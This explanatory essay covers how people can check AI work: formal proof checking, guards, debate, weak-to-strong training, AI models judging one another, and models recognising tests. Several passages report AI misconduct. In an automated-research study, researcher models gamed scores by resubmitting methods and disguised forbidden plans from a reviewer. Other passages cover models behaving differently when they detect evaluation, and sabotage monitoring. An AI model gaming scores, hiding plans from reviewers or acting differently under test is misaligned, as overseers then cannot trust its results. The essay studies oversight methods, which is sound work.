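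Most of a proof assistant such as Lean helps people find proofs, and an AI system can do that work too. The tools that find a proof don't have to be reliable, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. It confirms that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer that runs the kernel. Löb's theorem prevents Lean's rules from being used to fully prove their own soundness, but the user would have to trust those rules no matter which AI system she consulted.

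The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. If someone types in Goldbach's conjecture and leaves out the word "prime", the statement becomes "every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers", which has a one-line proof that the kernel will accept. Other slips are harder to see. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can change its meaning. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

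OpenAI showed the value of this division of labour on 8 September 2026, when it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It released a written proof and a Lean version. OpenAI took 17 hours to put the 166-page paper into Lean, a task that Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates would have taken people 132,800 hours by hand.

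Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness", which is fair if "its" refers to the theorem. The check does not give the same assurance about the written proof, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that passed. A user who saw only that the Lean proof passed might have concluded that her own proof was right.

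They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper needs control over four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate in her own work, because the Lean version doesn't support it, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

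The same can happen with ordinary advice. An AI system may write a program that passes every check but give a false explanation of how the program works.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions. The rest had only the written argument.

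The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error. Either way, somebody had to notice it, and a tired reader can miss a wrong sign. A proof checker's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before it.

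If a result has a Lean version, a mathematician can run the kernel and read the formal statement to know whether to believe the theorem. Otherwise she has to follow the whole argument, which is very hard in some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

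Someone who can't follow the argument has to go back to judging the model by its record. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn within a day, before many people could have read many of the papers, so the withdrawal rate of under half a percent is not a reliable error rate. The record also leaves out the problems that the model couldn't solve, which Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish, Infobae reports. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

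Somebody still has to decide whether a verified result matters. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it released ten results that all had Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

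A certificate is also useless to people who cannot see it. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decided what to do with them, so everyone else had to rely on the company's claim.

### Simple guards

Engineers who build aircraft and railway signals have long had to use components that they cannot fully check. They add a second, simpler component that monitors the first and steps in when it does something dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this for AI. They think that nobody understands the inner workings of AI systems well enough to rule out rare failures, and that testing alone can't rule them out either. So they try to shift as much trust as possible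 from the AI system to the component that guards it.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) uses automatic emergency braking as its main example. A self-driving car may use AI to recognise objects and plan its route, but its emergency brake needs only a radar and some well-understood equations of motion. Engineers can give strong assurance that the brake works, as long as they limit the claim to narrow conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph."

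The guard is easy to trust because it does so little, but it does nothing about hazards outside those conditions. It may also brake unnecessarily, perhaps because the car was already set to steer round the obstacle, and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a third system between the two. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The middle system, which uses a different AI model, detects only an unidentified object and changes lanes early, so the emergency brake rarely has to act. Nobody can give strong assurance for the middle system, but safety doesn't depend on it.

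A hospital could guard an AI system that advises on medicines in the same way. Before a recommendation reaches a doctor, an ordinary program checks each pair of drugs against a list of dangerous combinations and each dose against a table of maximum doses. The hospital no longer has to ask the AI system 30,000 test questions to learn how often it recommends a listed combination, because the program blocks every such recommendation. But the program will approve a safe dose of the wrong drug. Unlike Freivalds's test, which rejects almost every wrong answer, a guard rejects only the kinds that its designers thought of.

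Guards are harder to design when nobody knows what the system will be used for. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a general-purpose chatbot can have only weak guards, which check for very general faults such as breaking the law.

### Questioning a prover

If the system tells the couple that no seating plan meets their requirements, they can't check the answer by looking at a plan. The system could list every possible arrangement and point out what is wrong with each, but the list would be too long for them to read. For many questions of this kind, nobody knows of a short proof that would let someone check such an answer.

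In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes verify such claims by asking questions. Suppose a man claims that two wines taste different, and his friend can't tell them apart. She goes into the next room, tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass and asks him which wine it is. If the wines taste different to him, he is right every time. Otherwise he has to guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her excellent evidence of a difference she can't taste.

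This is an interactive proof. The checker asks questions that the prover can't predict, which protects the checker even if the prover is far more capable and completely untrustworthy. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with little time can in principle verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. But the problem must have an exact mathematical form. The checker in these proofs turns the claim into an equation and tests it at random points, and nobody knows how to do that with the claim that a company should open a second factory.

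### Debate

A second AI system can replace the random questions if it has a reason to find the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy for both systems.

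A dispute over a sum shows how a debate can settle a question that would take the judge too long to work through alone. A ledger has 1,048,576 entries, and the judge has time for only a few additions. One debater states the total, and the other disputes it. The first must then give a separate total for each half of the ledger. The judge checks that the two add up to the disputed total, so if that total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The second debater picks the half she thinks is wrong, and the first splits it again in the same way. After twenty splits they are arguing about a single entry, and the judge looks it up. He reaches the right verdict after twenty additions and one lookup, provided that at least one debater is competent and honest.

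Irving and his co-authors proved that debate between perfect players covers the same large class of problems as Shamir's theorem. They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. It was right 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

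### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

The ledger debate works because the honest debater knows which half is wrong. After running debates between people, Beth Barnes and Christiano wrote *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), which describes what happens when the honest debater doesn't know where the error is.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. He divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and asserts that each range contains no divisor. His opponent knows he is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. At least one of the million assertions must therefore be false. She would have to find a divisor to say which, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. If she picks a range at random, his assertion about it will almost certainly be true.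 He can make this argument without knowing which assertion is false either.

In this case the honest debater can win by showing the judge the fast test. Barnes and Christiano worried about questions where she knows the answer, perhaps from long experience, but has nothing as simple to show. The judge can't solve the problem by siding with whoever insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, correct argument.

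Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules to deal with this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. The prover breaks it down in turn, and this continues until the judge can settle what is left. A prover that has hidden a fault so well that it can't find the fault itself will also struggle to show which estimate is wrong.

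"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that, under its rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments aren't stable. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps and each is 99.9 percent likely, the conclusion is about 90 percent likely. If each step is 99 percent likely, the conclusion is about 37 percent likely. Debating a single step is unlikely to settle which estimate is right. The prover therefore has to find an argument that tolerates small errors, and nobody has shown that most true claims have one.

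### Debates in front of judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, tested whether human judges do better with a debate than with a single consultant. The judges answered questions about long stories they hadn't read. In some sessions, two human debaters who had the story argued for different answers. In others, a consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with a debate and 74 percent with a consultant.

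Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered correctly 60 percent of the time with neither the story nor any help, and 88 percent of the time with a debate. For language model judges, the figures were 48 and 76 percent.

In both experiments the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could rely on the quotations being genuine, which may account for much of the benefit. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single consultant on all of them. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed in mathematics, programming and logic, where there was no hidden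 text to quote.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it, with help from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate overall with two advisers than with one, but the sceptics gained much less than the others. Judging claims about a subject on which they already have opinions is closer to how people take advice than answering a quiz about an unread story. However, the improvement is far weaker than the guarantee of Freivalds's test, which can limit the chance of error to one in a million, and the experimenters could measure it only because they knew which claims were true.

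### Advice with nothing to verify

Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she should close her shop and take a job abroad. She can check its sums about her savings with a calculator and look up the visa rules it cites. But the system can't give her a proof that she should go, because that depends on how the shop would do if she stayed, how the job would turn out and how much she would miss her friends, none of which she can look up.

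A debate would bring out considerations on both sides, and it might expose a false claim about visas. But eventually one system would expect her to settle in well and the other wouldn't. The judge in the ledger debate could end the argument by reading one entry, but here she has only her own opinion on the question she asked. Much of the advice people want about strategy, values and the distant future is like this, and someone who accepts only answers she can verify will have to do without it.

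## The view that AI systems can check one another

The woman deciding whether to close her shop could show the advice to a second AI system and ask what is wrong with it. A second opinion from Google's Gemini helped Allan Brooks break free of his delusion, but when reporters gave a Gemini model parts of his conversation with ChatGPT, its replies continued the delusion. A second system helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, which can depend on what the user shows it.

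### More output than people can read

People cannot do all the checking, because AI systems produce far more than anyone can read. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitored its employees' use of Claude Code, a tool that Claude models use to write and run programs. For more than 90 percent of employees, Claude Opus 4.5 examined at least a tenth of the code changes and commands, flagging about 10,000 items a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records a week.

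Anthropic had some evidence that the monitor, Opus 4.5, worked. In a test on 187 invented records of subtle sabotage, it caught 91 percent. People can therefore measure a checker's reliability by planting faults for it to find. Anthropic did not test the Sonnet filter this way, although the filter removed some alarms before the researcher saw them.

The same idea might extend to systems more capable than any person. People start with a modest model whose answers they can check, and test it thoroughly. That model helps them test a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on. Finding a fault is often easier than producing faultless work, so each checker can be somewhat weaker than the system it checks. The chain starts from human knowledge, so it isn't circular in the way Roxanne's log was. If every step works, people have good grounds to trust a system whose work they couldn't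 judge directly.

When AI systems check one another in a chain, one mistaken approval can undermine the later checks, because the unsound system becomes the checker for the next one. If each check has a 5 percent chance of approving an unsound system, ten checks in a row all go right only about 60 percent of the time.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested one link of such a chain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman system, so they used GPT-4 to stand in for one and a small model to stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it answer new questions, and trained the strong model on those answers, mistakes included. The strong model could copy the mistakes or do better than the small model.

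They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best score is 90 percent, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. A method that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed raised this to nearly 80 percent. The students recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. A student can beat its teacher because it already learned much about the task in its original training, and it can tell which task to do even from faulty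 answers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models do this kind of research. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23 percent in seven. The automated work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

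Calculating the gap requires correct answers. The researchers had them in both experiments, but a developer supervising a truly superhuman system would have no best score to compare with.

### Automated alignment researchers

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that needed little human help to reduce political bias and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In a later, larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and made-up facts, to train out of smaller models.

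Five copies of Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and posted the score where the other copies could see it, and the copy then tried again.

For each test, the program calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 40 percent on one test and 10 percent on another gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 percent, and a method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one test for each fault from Opus 4.8, using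 the operating system to block access.

The leading methods improved the models' results on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods that went on to further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all of the simulated conversations. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours designing methods for seven of the faults. Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the figure for Opus 4.8 is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

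Another experiment resembles a step in the chain of trust. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72 percent.

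Opus 4.8 also did much of the checking in the main study. It read each method's code to make sure it broke no rules, such as the ban on training on test questions. Afterwards, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the researcher model had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

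These 39 are only the cases that one copy of Opus 4.8 recognised in another, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their researcher models weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but that a model more intent on a high score might. The hidden tests offer better protection because the operating system blocks access to them even if the reviewer misses an attempt to cheat.

Chen and colleagues could run those tests because people had already identified the ten faults and found ways to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with research that is hard to supervise. It warns that when an AI system does the research needed to make its successor safe, the work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if the system does not sabotage it. The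 developers would then build the next system, wrongly confident that it was safe. If the system instead found no solution, the developers would at least know that they had failed. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind.

### Claude models judging Claude models

Anthropic already relies on its models to evaluate one another, as shown in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models' abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems. The company noted the risk that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures its capabilities.

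Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6. It believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that persist across situations, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is weaker if any of the search for evidence ran on software that Opus 4.6 had repaired. The first reason avoids this problem because it draws largely on experience with earlier models. Anthropic also warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

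Opus 4.5 and earlier models did the automated grading in the audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour. Anthropic trusts these graders mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. Anthropic also tested whether Claude, acting as a monitor, would overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. It saw nothing worrying, but Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in that test too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of the card was "Claude evaluating Claude" with minimal or no human supervision. That seems too strong, given the hours of human review. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects more fairly that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity but did not resolve it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, credited Anthropic for its openness but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

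Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it had decided not to release to the public, review a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces part of the review from page 94 of the card. Mythos Preview wrote that the card disclosed the concerns that had received the most attention inside the company, but that staff had put the assessment together "under real time pressure". It found the evidence from internal use thinner than for some earlier releases, and Anthropic broadly agreed, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

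Mythos Preview was clearly capable of criticism. But it worked from Anthropic's draft and internal discussions, so it was better placed to judge whether the draft was fair than to find faults the tests had missed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May, with Opus 4.7 now one of the judges. Opus 4.7 summarised the new model's training records and graded how well it followed Anthropic's constitution. A variant of Opus 4.7 also worked with Mythos Preview on about 2,600 simulated investigations of the new model's behaviour. Critics object that models from one family, with similar training, may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged that some scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, though on fewer scenarios.

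The same concern applies to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the index had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and noted that its own models had done the rating. If those models overrate work by models like themselves, the index is too high.

Anthropic's audits have missed serious faults. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The AI graders may not have caused this, because the audits may never have put the models in the situations where they misbehaved. Anthropic has since added tests of such situations, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

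### What a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on how often it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. More generally, if each misses a proportion p of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

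The p² is what independent checkers would miss together. The most that two such checkers could possibly miss together is p, which happens when they miss exactly the same faults, so p(1 − p) is the largest possible excess over p². The correlation is the fraction of that excess that actually occurs. If it is 0.6, the two checkers jointly miss

0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 percent

of faults.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss the fault | Second misses it, if the first did |
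|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Suppose two checkers each catch 90 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. The second then catches only about a third of the faults that the first misses, so about 6 percent of all faults get past both. A less accurate checker can be more useful if its misses are independent of the first's. If it misses 30 percent of faults, only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent get past both.

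Adding more checkers of the same kind may hardly help. Suppose that each checker misses 10 percent of faults, and that on 60 percent of faults all the checkers succeed or fail together, while on the rest they work independently. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.6. Ten such checkers would still miss 6 percent of faults, because they share blind spots.

### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

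Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

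Accurate models agree often just because they are both usually right, which makes raw agreement a poor measure of similarity. Two models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 percent of them even if their errors are independent. Shashwat Goel and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). In its simplest form, their measure is

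similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. For equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, this is also the correlation between their errors, so a tester could use it in the formula for joint misses.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, student models gained more from teacher models whose knowledge differed from their own. All three findings are evidence against relying on a chain of similar models to check one another.

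A judge may also favour work that it recognises as its own. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. Among newer Claude models, Anthropic found only modest self-preference in Sonnet 4.5 and effectively none in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of the Mythos Preview system card, puts the bias of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

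In these tests, Anthropic told the judge that the work was Claude's and looked for favouritism. A judge with no favouritism can still overlook a mistake it would have made itself. The correlation between the judge's errors and those of the system it checks is a more direct measure of that problem.

### A fault that passes from one compiler to the next

In the 1980s Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case of a checker that hides a fault. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) he explained how someone could hide a trap in one:

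1. He changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes again.
3. He compiles this altered source code once and then deletes both changes from it.

Anyone can now read the source code and find nothing wrong. But people need a compiler to turn that code into a program, and the one they have puts both changes back every time.

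A series of AI models could pass on a fault even if nobody intended it. If an AI judge overlooks a certain kind of bad reasoning, the next model in the series could pass the judge's evaluation despite reasoning this way, and then overlook the same fault when it judges its own successor.

David A. Wheeler described a remedy for Thompson's problem in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The tester uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's published source code. This produces a new compiler that should do exactly what the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different because another compiler produced it. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, this second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit,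 so a hidden trap would show up as a difference.

The second compiler can be slow and have faults, as long as those faults don't affect this test and the compiler doesn't contain the same trap. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code for traps.

AI advice doesn't allow such an exact comparison, because two sound advisers might word the same answer differently or reasonably disagree about whether the woman should close her shop. She can still ask a model from another developer and look into any disagreement. She should give the second model only her question, because the first model's conversation could lead it into the same mistake.

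Two unrelated compilers are also unlikely to contain the same trap by accident. But AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and Kim and colleagues found that the best of them share many errors. A model from another company is probably a more independent checker than a second copy of the same model, but less independent than Wheeler's second compiler.

### Whether it is circular for models to judge models

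*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the design of these arrangements and that better models cannot solve it. The paper divides the tools an AI agent uses into three kinds. Some observe the world, as a sensor or a database query does. Some compute results from those observations, for example by sorting them. Others generate new claims, as a language model does.

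Many agents treat any tool's output as an observation. To assess a task, an agent might call a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the agent records this as a fact, although neither model has observed anything. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, because a weakly supported claim gains authority only by passing through a trusted channel.

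One argument against relying on AI systems to check one another has been stated as a theorem. Suppose a design does not distinguish an agent's claims from those of its tools, accepts every tool's output as an observation, and lets that output influence which claims the agent asserts. Then claims made by language models will help justify claims made by language models. Using a stronger model as the checker does not solve this problem, because its answer is still a claim and not an observation.

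The conclusion follows from these assumptions, and it is sensible to label a model's opinion as an opinion. But Romanchuk and Bondar go too far in concluding that an AI judge's verdict adds no support. They hold that a step adds support only if it brings in new observations or rules that someone has independently shown to be correct, which leaves out measured reliability. Once Roxanne has compared her gauge with the dipstick for ten days, the next reading is good evidence about the fuel, and the same is true of a judge that people have tested on known cases. Anthropic's monitor caught 91 percent of the planted sabotage, so an alarm from it is evidence of sabotage, provided that it rarely raises one over harmless work. The earlier tests of the monitor supplied the necessary observations.

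In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) looked for outside evidence about an AI judge at Reddit, where they work. A model had made more than 193,000 moderation decisions about posts, and Reddit enforced none of those decisions. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audited each decision by checking whether the written rules could justify it. When the first model would have kept a post that human moderators had removed, the auditor found the decision defensible about 80 percent of the time.

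This could mean that the human moderators often go beyond the written rules, or that the auditor is too lenient towards other models. O'Herlihy and Català give four reasons to reject the second explanation:

- **The auditor approved most of the decisions.** They claim that a biased auditor would have approved few of them. This gets the logic backwards, because an auditor biased in the first model's favour would approve many.
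- **The auditor responded to the rules.** It judged 37,286 decisions under three versions of the same rules. With only the rules' headings, it thought that the opposite decision was also possible in 18.2 percent of cases, and with the full text in 7.4 percent. So the rules do affect its verdicts, but it could still be misreading them.
- **Two signals agreed.** Cases that the auditor called ambiguous were also those on which its results varied most when it repeated the audit. Both signals come from the same auditor, so they could share its blind spots.
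- **People agreed with the auditor.** A group of 121 people rated 30 cases without its help, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with its verdicts.

Only the last of these comes from outside the auditor. It is evidence that the auditor tracks something people can also see in the rules, though 30 cases are too few to show which kinds of post it gets wrong. The study was fairly easy to run because an ordinary person can read a post and a rule in a few minutes. Validating an AI judge of long research projects in the same way would require experts with time to assess those projects, and the shortage of such experts is a main reason for using AI judges.

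## Whether behaviour in a test shows how the system reasons in use

Suppose experts examine an AI system's reasoning on a hundred cases and find it sound every time. Their work helps a later user only if the system reasons the same way when nobody is examining it. A thermometer works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, but some products behave differently when they are tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

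Language models can often recognise a test too, usually without being designed to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they disagree about how much it undermines testing. OpenAI still uses fixed tests, alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers such tests useful for comparing models and noticing when one gets worse, even though a model may reason about how the test will grade it. The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious about its own tests. In comments printed in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the institute wrote that it could not be confident that good results reflected behaviour in use, because the model might have recognised the test and acted on that without mentioning it.

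How far a test misleads depends on two quantities. Suppose a system gives bad advice 2 percent of the time when it takes a question for a test, and 20 percent of the time when it takes the question for a real one. It recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real questions for tests. The tester then sees bad advice in 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 percent of cases, while users get it in 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2 percent. If test questions and real questions are otherwise alike,

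gap = (share of tests taken for tests − share of real questions taken for tests) × (change in behaviour when the system takes a question for a test)

Here that is 0.7 × 18, or 12.6 percentage points. There is no gap if the system can't tell tests from real use, or if it can but behaves the same way in both.

### How often models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random test and one random real conversation, it would give the test the higher probability 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

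Developers more often count how many times a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic found such remarks in about 6 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit, mainly in the most extreme scenarios. Opus 5 made fewer of them a month later, and Anthropic doesn't know why. In two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had worked to make its scenarios more realistic, Opus 5 mentioned being in a test 9.8 percent of the time in one and 2.8 percent in the other.

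Those low figures are weak evidence of what the model can recognise. When the institute showed Opus 5 real records of use next to synthetic copies and asked which was which, the model was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7.

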